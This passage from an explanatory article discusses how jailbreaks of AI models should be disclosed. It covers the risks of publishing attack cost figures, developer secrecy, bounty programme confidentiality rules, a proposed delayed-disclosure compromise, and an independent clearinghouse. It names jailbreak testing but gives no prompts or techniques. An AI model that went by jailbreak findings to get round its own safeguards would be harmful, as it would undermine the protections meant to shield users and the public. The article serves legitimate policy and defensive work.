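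Publishing cost figures alone still carries some risk, because attackers can use them to choose which model to try. This seems a weaker reason for secrecy, since an attacker can test several models in an afternoon, while a customer or regulator usually has no other way to compare them.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. If only the developer sees the evidence behind a cost estimate, outsiders can't tell whether the estimate is honest. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers grade the severity of reported jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished rules, and have an incentive to play them down. They also cite legal scholars who have warned that developers may avoid documenting risks because a record could help someone sue them for negligence.

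Current disclosure rules vary even within one company. Anthropic's bounty programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks forbids participants from disclosing them without consent, even after Anthropic has fixed them. Its programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 pays nothing but requires no confidentiality agreement. Researchers may report the same jailbreak to other companies and publish their findings once they agree the timing with Anthropic.

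Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a compromise in which researchers would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but could describe their work in general terms after the developer had fixed the problem or a set period had passed. Researchers could tell governments and other affected developers immediately. FAR.AI's leaderboard report takes a similar approach, including shortened examples of harmful answers without the jailbreaks that produced them. FAR.AI sent the full transcripts privately to the companies concerned.

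How long to wait before publishing is harder to settle. Google argues that disclosure programmes are the wrong solution for jailbreaks because jailbreaks take "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. If Google is right, waiting for a fix could take years, and publishing at a fixed deadline could reveal a jailbreak that still works.

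Most of the template avoids this problem, because the dates, costs, intervals and failed runs contain no instructions. A tester could publish those immediately and withhold only the prompts and outputs. For the most dangerous subjects, the tester could also withhold the exact request that was cheapest to get answered and name only its domain.

Someone outside the company still needs to check the figures against the full records. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive jailbreak reports, grade them, coordinate fixes and publish statistics on how long the fixes take. The clearinghouse could also recalculate a tester's costs from the confidential logs. The CERT Coordination Center has coordinated the disclosure of ordinary software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to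 the center.
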